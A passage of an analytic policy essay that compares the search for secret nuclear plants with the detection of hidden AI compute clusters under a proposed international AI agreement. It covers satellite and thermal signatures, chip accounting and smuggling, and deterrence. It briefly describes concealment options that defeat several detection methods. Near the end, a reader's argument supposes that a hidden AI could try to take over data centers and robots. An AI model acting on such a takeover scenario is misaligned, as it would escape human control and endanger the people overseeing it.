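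Accounts differ on who found Natanz. An Iranian opposition group made the site public in August 2002, after Iran had worked on centrifuges in secret for more than 15 years, according to Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, takes the case as evidence that satellite analysts need to be told roughly where to look. Baker is persuaded by a different account, in which American intelligence told the IAEA about the site before the group made it public. The site was conspicuous during construction, because builders dug its two underground halls, each about 30,000 square meters, as open pits.

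Syria built a reactor with North Korean help at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates, and gave it plain outer walls and a flat roof to hide its shape. American officials later said their analysts had spotted the building in satellite images but couldn't tell what it was for. In spring 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside, and that September it bombed the site. Once running, the reactor would have released about as much heat as a data center with 20,000 H100s, and Syria had laid pipes to send that heat into the river. The reactor never started, so nobody learned whether this would have worked.

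Syria's purchases also left evidence, though it was useful mainly in hindsight. Baker describes large orders between 2002 and 2006 for barite, a mineral that builders add to concrete to block radiation. Syria told the IAEA that the barite was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. After the bombing, the deliveries stopped at Syria's request.

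Intelligence agencies have not said how they found out about Fordow. Iran told the IAEA about the plant in September 2009, days before the American, British and French leaders announced it, and reportedly did so only because it had learned that they knew.

North Korea's enrichment halls are the least encouraging cases. In November 2010 the government showed visiting American scientists a finished hall at Yongbyon, the most closely watched nuclear complex in the country. Workers had fitted it out inside an existing building after the inspectors left in 2009. The suspected plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang, became public only in 2018. Analysts suspect it because of the building's size, location, security and heat, but no inspector has been inside. Wood and colleagues wrote in 2008 that no evidence of a North Korean enrichment plant had emerged, but if analysts are right about Kangson, its shell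 had already been standing for about five years.

Purchases had revealed the North Korean program much earlier. Israel Defense's *Unraveling North Korea's Centrifuge Program* lists a shipment of 22 tons of high-strength aluminum tubes that authorities blocked in April 2003, along with orders for magnets, vacuum pumps and special oils. The orders showed that North Korea wanted centrifuges, but no outsider saw a hall full of them until seven years later. Procurement intelligence was more effective against Libya. In October 2003 Western governments, which had an informant inside the network selling the parts, stopped a ship carrying centrifuge components, and Libya gave up its program two months later.

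### How inspectors search

For its first decades the IAEA hardly looked for secret plants. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors count, weigh, seal and film it. Baker found no case of a state diverting a bomb's worth of material from a site under these agreements. States that wanted a bomb built separate, secret plants. The treaty's negotiators had expected national intelligence agencies to find such plants. They had also thought most states incapable of building a complete fuel cycle on their own, and doubted that governments would let inspectors search freely.

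Iraq discredited the first two assumptions, and in 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that over half of the treaty's non-nuclear members have since accepted. A state that joins must also report on uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and closed nuclear sites, and inspectors can visit these at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples almost anywhere in the country. If the state cannot open a building, it must try to satisfy the inspectors at a neighboring location or in some other way.

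Environmental sampling makes a short visit worthwhile. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and laboratories look for uranium particles whose composition shows that somebody has processed the uranium. The IAEA first did this in Iraq after the war. More recently it sampled three suspected sites in Iran, having learned of at least some of them from other governments, and found processed uranium at all three, which Iran struggled to explain.

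The agency began using satellite images only in the 1990s. The images help inspectors plan visits and check what states tell them. For example, Iran reported no activity at one site during a period when commercial images showed activity there.

India's 1974 nuclear test, which used material from a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes, led exporting countries to coordinate their trigger lists of nuclear goods subject to export controls. A second list, for goods that also have non-nuclear uses, followed the discovery of Iraq's secret program. An order for listed goods can tip off an intelligence agency even if the sale never happens.

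These tools mostly help inspectors confirm a suspicion. Baker examined the four states where the IAEA investigated what proved to be undeclared nuclear facilities. Tips from intelligence agencies were the main or only starting point in Syria, North Korea and Iran, and the outcome of the war was the starting point in Iraq. None of the four investigations began with the IAEA's own routine work. For 2021, the agency was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both kinds of safeguards agreement had undeclared nuclear activities.

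### A plant the size of a cafeteria

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued that the search for secret nuclear plants was becoming hopeless. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, so that the heavier atoms collect near the wall. The basic design dates from the 1960s, and Kemp concluded from the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries that nearly any state could now build it without foreign help or controlled materials. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, repeats Kemp's description of a plant that could make one bomb's worth of uranium a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million.

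Habib's arithmetic agrees. The standard measure of enrichment effort is the separative work unit, and 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium takes about 5,000 of them. A Pakistani P-2 centrifuge provides five a year:

5,000 ÷ 5 = 1,000 centrifuges, drawing 1,000 × 200 W = 200 kW

The centrifuges in a secret uranium enrichment plant would take up about 500 square meters. Wood and colleagues estimate that a typical centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square meter, much like a food-service building, and conclude that infrared images can't reveal it. The gas in most of the pipes is below atmospheric pressure, so air leaks in and almost no uranium leaks out, and detectors more than a few kilometers away would find nothing.

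Kemp concludes that governments should address the reasons states want the bomb, such as threats from their neighbors. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp accepts that poor management held back a few programs, including Libya's, but does not accept that technology controls can last forever. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, called Kemp's article a contribution to a debate that has divided American specialists since 1945. Jenkins accepts that 13 of 20 states built enrichment technology without outside help, but thinks controls are still worth having because they slow a program down. A slower program also gives investigators more time to find it.

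Kemp and others have looked for a signature that Kemp's small plant would still have. Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, proposed looking for the factories that turn uranium into gas for the centrifuges, because a leak there produces dust that no other industry makes. Cheap sealed boxes around a country could sample the air for this dust, and analysts would then use weather records to trace it to within a few city blocks. But Kemp (2016), in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, reports that nobody has deployed a robust system and that simple countermeasures might defeat one. Habib calculated that the motors of 1,000 centrifuges emit a magnetic signal detectable at 0.5 to 3 km. A 10 mm aluminum casing around each motor cuts that range to a few hundred meters at most.

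A press report seems to contradict the claim about infrared. Space Daily's *New North Korean uranium plant in operation* quotes a South Korean newspaper, whose unnamed source said that infrared cameras had detected heat when a new centrifuge plant at Yongbyon started up. If the report is true, it shows that analysts can notice a change at a building they already watch, but it is little evidence that they could find an unknown plant among thousands of warm buildings.

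Trade records might also help find secret nuclear plants. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, and C4ADS spent two years testing whether software could pick out nuclear smuggling in public data. They describe the work in *Signals in the Noise*, which is unrelated to the study of out-of-control AI with the same title. The method suits programs that buy abroad, but Kemp argues that a careful state no longer has to buy abroad.

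The best reply may be that every known program was much larger than the cafeteria-sized plant Kemp described. Iran and North Korea installed thousands of machines, and they needed pilot plants, uranium conversion and foreign suppliers. Kemp told MIT in 2018 that producing the material is a major operation that takes people and time, which gives traditional intelligence a chance to detect it. In the earlier illustration, a project of 300 people had a 59 percent chance of exposure within three years, while one of 50 people, closer to Kemp's few dozen technicians, had a 14 percent chance. A state that built the small version would be much less likely to be exposed, and if one has done so undetected, it would be missing from the table.

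### A centrifuge plant beside an AI cluster

The figures for the cluster come from earlier sections.

| | Centrifuge plant for one bomb a year | Cluster of 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | About 500 m² | About 2,000 m² |
| Electricity | 0.2 MW | 10 to 14 MW |
| Heat per square meter | 160 to 400 W | 5,000 to 7,000 W |
| Telltale emissions | Traces of uranium compounds | None |
| Key equipment | Within reach of most states | Chips mostly from one company |
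| Cost of equipment | $20 million or more | About $440 million |
| Time to a dangerous result | About a year | 33 days for 10^25 operations, 11 months for 10^26 |

The cluster is much easier to find by its electricity use and heat. It draws at least fifty times as much power as the centrifuges and gives off more than ten times as much heat per square meter. In this it is closer to the older gaseous diffusion plants, which pushed uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers and used about 10,000 watts per square meter. Researchers have had some success studying those plants in free satellite images. *Monitoring large enrichment plants using thermal imagery from commercial satellites* (Bernstein, 2001) used Landsat images of one in Ohio, and Arms Control Wonk (2015) describes a Chinese plant whose halls are warm enough to stand out even in 100-meter pixels. But diffusion halls are enormous,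 while a 2,000-square-meter cluster covers only a fifth of one such pixel.

Methods that relied on heat stopped working for new enrichment plants once states switched from diffusion to centrifuges, which use less power. AI computing is also becoming more efficient, though more gradually. A cluster with as little power as Habib's centrifuge plant would hold only 140 to 200 H100s today.

Nuclear work is easier to detect afterward than AI computing. Uranium particles stay in a building for years, and inspectors still found some at Al Kibar in June 2008, nine months after the bombing and after Syria had cleared the ruins. Chips leave no residue, so once an owner has removed them, nothing in the hall shows what they computed. Baker knows of no obvious AI counterpart to environmental sampling.

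Hiding a nuclear plant is incriminating in itself, because states seldom have a peaceful reason to do so. A data center might go unreported because its owner is protecting a commercial secret or filed a form late. An AI agreement could make unreported sites more suspicious by requiring owners to report every data center above a certain size, but inspectors would still have to distinguish violators from a vast civilian industry.

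The supply chain gives AI inspectors a strong advantage over nuclear inspectors. A state can avoid inspected uranium by mining its own, using about five and a half tonnes of natural uranium for each bomb, and making its own centrifuges. To avoid monitored chip factories, it would have to build a secret one, and no state has made competitive AI chips without foreign machinery.

### What carries over to AI

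Baker, who did the study mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, is cautiously optimistic about AI treaties. The strongest verification system for each kind of nuclear agreement has had no known major failure, and no state has acquired nuclear weapons while remaining a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Baker expects that, with some preparation, the main obstacles to AI verification, such as secrecy and cost, will be no worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame. Much of that preparation is technical work on inspecting chips without exposing their owners' secrets.

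This optimism applies to monitoring AI chips that inspectors can reach, and much less to finding hidden buildings. The Additional Protocol's clean record is short, and Baker calls the system nearly untested against secret plants because hardly any state has pursued a bomb while under it. Iran is the one known exception, and the IAEA discovered undeclared activity there with help from tips.

Baker also recommends starting with a limited system that can grow, because each strong nuclear regime replaced a weaker one. The risk is that the system stays limited. For more than two decades, inspectors monitored declared nuclear sites while Iraq and others built undeclared ones. An AI agreement that covered only registered data centers would likewise encourage countries to build unregistered ones.

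The record best supports the view that remote search works as one layer among several. In the table, people and documents usually identified a site, satellite images located or measured it, and inspectors supplied the proof. It also helps to have a layer that the suspected state can't shut off. Satellites could still observe North Korea after it expelled the inspectors, though they were not enough.

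This history gives the least support to the view that large sites are too big to hide. Tarmiya had the power supply of a large AI data center, and nobody recognized it as a nuclear plant. Analysts saw the building at Al Kibar and couldn't identify it. A large AI cluster would be easier to find today than Tarmiya was, because images are far better and more frequent than in 1991, and burying the power cable, as at Tarmiya, would not hide the cooling of a 100 MW cluster. But Tarmiya shows that an analyst who expects one kind of plant can overlook another.

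The nuclear record supports chip tracking, though indirectly. Counting uranium and plutonium at declared sites seems to have worked so well that cheats avoided it, and chip counts are much harder to avoid. IFP's hope that intelligence agencies could do much of the work alone is reasonable for finding sites eventually, but less so for finding them quickly.

### The sites nobody has found

The six sites stayed hidden for a total of 37.5 years. If every hidden site had the same chance of exposure each year, and North Korea's own disclosure counts as an exposure, the best estimate of that chance is:

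6 exposures ÷ 37.5 years of hiding = 16 percent a year

Suppose a hidden cluster takes 16 months to build, as the first building at Abilene did, and then trains for 11 months. If the chance of discovery is 16 percent a year, the cluster would finish undiscovered about two times in three.

Even that figure is probably too high, because the table can include only sites that somebody found. A site that is still secret would add years of hiding to the calculation but no exposure. If three undiscovered sites had each stayed hidden for 20 years, the rate would drop to 6 percent. Even more detail about the known cases couldn't rule that out. The record could easily have misled specialists about Iraq. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, they might have gone on citing it in the 1990s as a country where inspections worked.

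Baker offers two reasons to think that few nuclear secrets remain. States want the bomb largely for deterrence and prestige, which both depend on others knowing about it. New leaders also tend to disclose what their predecessors hid. The first reason is weaker for AI, since a government could use a model for hacking or weapons research without revealing that it exists.

Disclosures by new leaders, or after a war or a change of policy, could help correct the record because they do not depend on a successful search. Yugoslavia, Brazil, South Africa, Iraq and Libya all revealed secret nuclear work in this way, some more fully than others. Historians could use the files of foreign intelligence services to count how many of those activities the services already knew about, and for how long. The share they had missed would be a fairer measure of remote search than a list of its successes, though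 five countries is a small sample and the most useful files are probably still classified.

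## How much hidden computing power would matter

A government that signs an AI agreement can't be certain that its rival has no hidden cluster, just as nobody can rule out another secret centrifuge plant. So the government has to judge how much computing power the rival could hide and what a project of that size could achieve before someone discovered it.

### Four chances to catch one site

If satellite photographs, thermal images, electricity records and informants each had a 50 percent chance of exposing a hidden site, and they failed independently, there would be a 94 percent chance that at least one would expose it.

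The chance of detection falls quickly if one concealment step defeats several methods. An owner who puts the cluster in a disused mine, cools it with seawater and runs it on a small reactor leaves little for photographs, thermal images or utility records to show. Investigators must then rely on informants alone, with a 50 percent chance of finding the cluster. If the concealment has a 50 percent chance of working, the overall chance of detection is about 72 percent, slightly less than two independent methods would give. Informants might do better than 50 percent, because a mine and a reactor need more workers.

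The 94 percent figure also depends on investigators following up every flag. In the earlier example of 5,000 buildings that could hold a cluster, if each method wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, investigators would have to check about 200 innocent buildings. If they acted only when two methods agreed, they would have about three false alarms, but their chance of catching the real site would drop to 69 percent. Only a government searching its own territory could easily check 200 buildings.

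Wasil and colleagues, who proposed the "Swiss cheese" model, note that nobody yet knows how well some of the chip-based methods work in practice. MIRI, where Scher, Thiergart and Rahman did their work, is more confident about detecting clusters split over many sites. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that several methods together make it highly unlikely that an evader could keep such an operation secret. This conclusion applies to a pause under MIRI's proposed agreement, which would also track chips.

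### Chips that nobody can place

Counting chips is unlikely to fail for the same reasons as searching for buildings, because hiding a building in a mine doesn't account for a missing shipment of chips. The count also puts an upper limit on how many chips all the world's hidden clusters could contain.

Of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, 4.5 million (22 percent) have no known owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to reduce that to roughly a million (5 percent). A million H100s would need 1,000 to 1,400 MW, as much as one of the largest campuses or 100 to 140 sites of 10 MW. Most of the missing chips are probably not hidden, since universities, small cloud companies and resellers seldom announce what they own. But too many are missing to reassure anyone who fears that one state holds a large share of them.

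Smuggling is one way that chips go uncounted. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, which is direct evidence for the low end of the range, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling.

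Individual investigations uncover small pieces of this trade. C4ADS (2026) traced 50 shipments through Southeast Asia worth $13.4 million, which would buy about 300 H100s at the price Rahman uses. It also examined Megaspeed, a Singapore company that press reports describe as the region's largest importer of NVIDIA hardware. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion worth between 2022 and 2025, enough for roughly 100,000 H100s. Its ultimate owners may have ties to China, though that doesn't prove the chips went there. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, counted six news outlets that had independently reported large-scale smuggling, with totals for 2024 ranging from tens to hundreds of thousands of chips.

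A smuggled chip may be in a data center that everyone knows about. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) cites a senior American official who said that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, the generation before Rubin. The official thought the chips were probably at the company's data center in Inner Mongolia and declined to explain how the government knew. This is one unnamed person's account, but if it is right, American intelligence connected banned chips to a particular site, which photographs can't do.

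Smuggled chips would be among the hardest to register under an agreement, because the manufacturer's records may end at a front company and the owners would have to admit to breaking American export controls. An amnesty for chips registered in the first few months would remove one reason to hide them.

### A Chinese project with a year's head start

For its Plan A scenario, the AI Futures Project estimated with 80 percent confidence that China could divert enough chips to acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence of violation". The estimate assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. A reader quotes this passage in the discussion below *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the project's list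 of open questions, and gives the median as 1.5 million H100e.

The median does not account for detection. In the scenario, the covert project has only about 500,000 H100e, at a site under a hydroelectric dam. The world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029 and uses about half of them for AI research. The median is therefore 0.75 percent of the world total, and the scenario's figure is 0.25 percent. In Scott Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten, 1.5 percent stays hidden, which is close to the top of the model's range.

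Real smugglers seem to have obtained a larger share of the world's computing power than the model allows. Epoch AI's first list of data centers implies a world total of about 17 million H100e in late 2025, and even its lowest smuggling estimate is 1.7 percent of that. The comparison is imperfect because the smugglers had several years and faced weak enforcement, and because investigators have found evidence of roughly as many chips as the lowest estimate. But a one-year head start is also short for a state that may need three years to dig an underground hall. If the state started buying earlier, it could get more chips before anyone began counting them.

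Because of the word "unambiguous", the model's estimate of what China could get away with also includes diversions that American analysts strongly suspected but could not prove.

A government could test the estimate on friendly territory by randomly drawing 3,000 chips from manufacturers' sales records and sending people to find each one. About three would be missing if the true share were 0.1 percent, and about 42 if it were 1.4 percent. Broken and resold chips would raise the count, so the result would be another upper limit.

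### How slowly a hidden project would move

The AI Futures Project thinks that a covert project with so few chips would advance slowly. Its best guess in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* is that ten times less computing power for research makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, go six times slower. The 80 percent interval is 3.5 to 8 times. If the same rule holds for each further factor of ten, then:

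slowdown = 6^log10(full research computing power ÷ hidden computing power)

Full research computing power is the 100 million H100e that the scenario's companies use for research in 2029. For the median covert project, the ratio is 67 and the slowdown is about 26, so the project would need about 26 years to do what the full effort does in one. The table applies the formula across the model's range.

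| Hidden H100e | Share of world total | Facility power with Rubin chips | Years to match one year of full effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 56 MW | About 130 (30 to 270) |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 140 MW | About 60 (18 to 120) |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 420 MW | About 26 (10 to 44) |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 780 MW | About 16 (7 to 25) |

Applying the rule repeatedly is a crude extrapolation, but it shows how much the answer depends on the hidden share. The power column also matters because it affects the chance of detection. The median project would fill 42 sites of 10 MW each. If investigators had an independent 5 percent chance of finding each site, they would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one.

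One reader estimated that the scenario's covert project reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, around 2044. That is about 14 years of work, compared with roughly one for companies that never paused. This is surprisingly fast by the arithmetic in the table, though the reader thought it implausibly slow. The project is probably this fast because it benefits from legal research, which Plan A requires companies to publish. A reply to another reader likewise distinguishes algorithms, which spread to covert projects, from computing power, which doesn't. Plan A therefore lets the world's stock of chips grow while restraining progress in algorithms.

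That reader had objected that, by one estimate, 1.5 million H100e can perform at least as many operations a second as 1.5 million human brains need. If somebody discovered an algorithm as efficient as the brain's, a shortage of chips would no longer hold the covert project back. The reader also asked what would stop the project from rediscovering algorithms that everyone else had banned. The AI Futures Project has no firm answer, and lists as an open question how much limits on large experiments would slow progress in algorithms.

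A covert project could also steal a finished model, or train its own model on a legal one's answers (known as distillation). Either could save it much of the computing counted in the table. In the scenario, the governments soon become confident they can prevent this, and resume building larger models in January 2030. The AI Futures Project says the date could be later, but the plan needs governments to agree eventually on whether theft is possible.

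Another reader suggested that GPUs may mostly break after about five years of use. If so, a project that couldn't replace them would lose much of its computing power long before 2044, which favors the plan. But the five-year figure is a rough impression, and a careful owner could store spares.

The project attributes most of its uncertainty about the slowdown to not knowing how fast software is improving now. An AI company could help by giving similar research teams budgets that differed tenfold and comparing their progress after a year. Even a clear result would test the rule across only a tenfold difference, while the median covert project has almost 100 times less computing power than the full effort.

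### A slowdown can tolerate more than a halt

Under Plan A, legal projects keep advancing at a controlled pace, so a hidden project has to advance faster than they do to get ahead. Plan A aims for trustworthy AI by about 2040. If the table is roughly right, a project with 1 percent of the world's chips would probably not get far enough ahead by then to matter, unless it found a much better algorithm or stole a model.

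Under a full halt, the legal frontier doesn't move, and a hidden project takes the lead as soon as it improves on the best existing model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) is a draft treaty for such a halt, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop dangerous advances while keeping today's beneficial applications available. It would ban training runs of 10^24 operations or more. 1,000 H100s can perform that many operations in 33 days at a site of 1 to 1.4 MW, which a satellite search would probably miss.

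A project could break the limit without building anything dangerous. The largest models have probably taken several hundred times as much computation as the limit allows, although most of this year's Claude models took less than a hundred times as much. But a halt may last for decades, and the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling. One of the scenario's authors thinks that a covert project with 100,000 chips would confer little strategic advantage under Plan A but might confer more under a long halt. By 2040 the project's algorithms might be ten to a hundred times better than in 2030, which could put it a few years from automating AI research.

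A reader who favors a halt, and who would also destroy the chip factories, disagreed. They thought espionage was more than 70 percent likely to expose the project, and expected other states to bomb it. A hidden AI would also have little to seize in a world without large data centers and robots, whereas under Plan A it could try to take over both. The 70 percent is a guess, but the nuclear record supports a similar figure. The cumulative chance of exposure passes 70 percent after seven years if the annual chance is 16 percent, and after about 20 years if it is 6 percent.

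A halt also gives a covert project less help from outside, because the draft treaty bans research toward superintelligence and there would be fewer new papers to learn from. A halt would avoid what the researcher Tom Davidson calls "dry tinder", the large stock of legal chips that Plan A would build up. As that stock grows, a hidden 1 percent matters less while the deal lasts, but governments could turn more chips to dangerous research if the deal collapsed.

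### Whether the risk of discovery is enough

Verifiers don't have to find every cluster if the chance that they will find one stops a rival from building it. Suppose a government would gain G from a hidden project that succeeded and lose L if someone exposed it. Cheating is a bad bet when the chance of exposure, p, is high enough:

p > G ÷ (G + L)

If the loss from exposure would be three times the gain from success (G), a 25 percent chance of detection is enough to deter. But if success would bring lasting military dominance, G is so large that even a 90 percent chance may not deter.

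A slower project gives investigators more time to find it. If the chance of exposure is 16 percent a year, a covert project lasting 14 years has a 91 percent chance of being exposed. At 6 percent a year, the chance is 58 percent. The 27-month cluster in the previous section had only about a one in three chance of exposure, even at the higher rate. Keeping chips scarce therefore delays a covert project and, by delaying it, makes exposure more likely.

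In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known deterrence argument about AI. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would sabotage any rival's project that threatened to give it decisive power, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centers. The threat of sabotage would discourage such projects without a treaty or inspectors. States would have to notice only projects large enough to give a rival decisive power, so MAIM works best while dangerous clusters are giant campuses. It offers less protection against a hidden cluster, because states can't strike a data center they haven't located.

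Plan A includes a form of deterrence that doesn't require knowing where the hidden cluster is. The United States would put new data centers in a country such as Mongolia, and China would put its own in a country such as Canada, where the other side could destroy them without bloodshed. A government with proof of a covert project could threaten to destroy the cheater's legal chips, though it would expect to lose its own in return.

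*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on the scenario, objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before a government carries out this threat. One of the scenario's authors replied that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the status quo and invited better proposals. The critic then contrasted the threat with nuclear deterrence, in which radar can detect a missile launch and each side knows that the other can detect one. A dangerous advance in AI would give no such signal, and experts would argue about whether it had happened. Leaders might therefore doubt that a rival would carry out the threat over AI, but fear that it would do so over something else.

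The objection is weaker for undeclared clusters. If the agreement requires owners to report every cluster, an unreported one is a violation whatever it computes. Before an inspection, though, the evidence might be a gap in the chip accounts or a warm shed that nobody can explain. Baker and colleagues' idea of treating a refused inspection as a violation would help by giving a suspicious government a clear event to respond to.

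The threat also has to be believable. Some Americans seriously advocated a preventive war against the Soviet nuclear program, but the United States never started one. Israel bombed Syria's reactor, but only after obtaining photographs from inside it, and Syria was much less able to retaliate than China or the United States would be.

Deterrence also depends on why a government signed. One reader of the scenario argued that each side would gain from secretly building an AI slightly stronger than the agreed limit, however low the limit was. Another expected that governments willing to accept such a drastic deal would be too afraid of AI to cheat. A government that fears losing control of AI gains less from a secret project, so a modest chance of exposure may be enough to deter it. A government that signs mainly because it is losing the race has more to gain from catching up in secret. In the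 scenario, China signs for both reasons.
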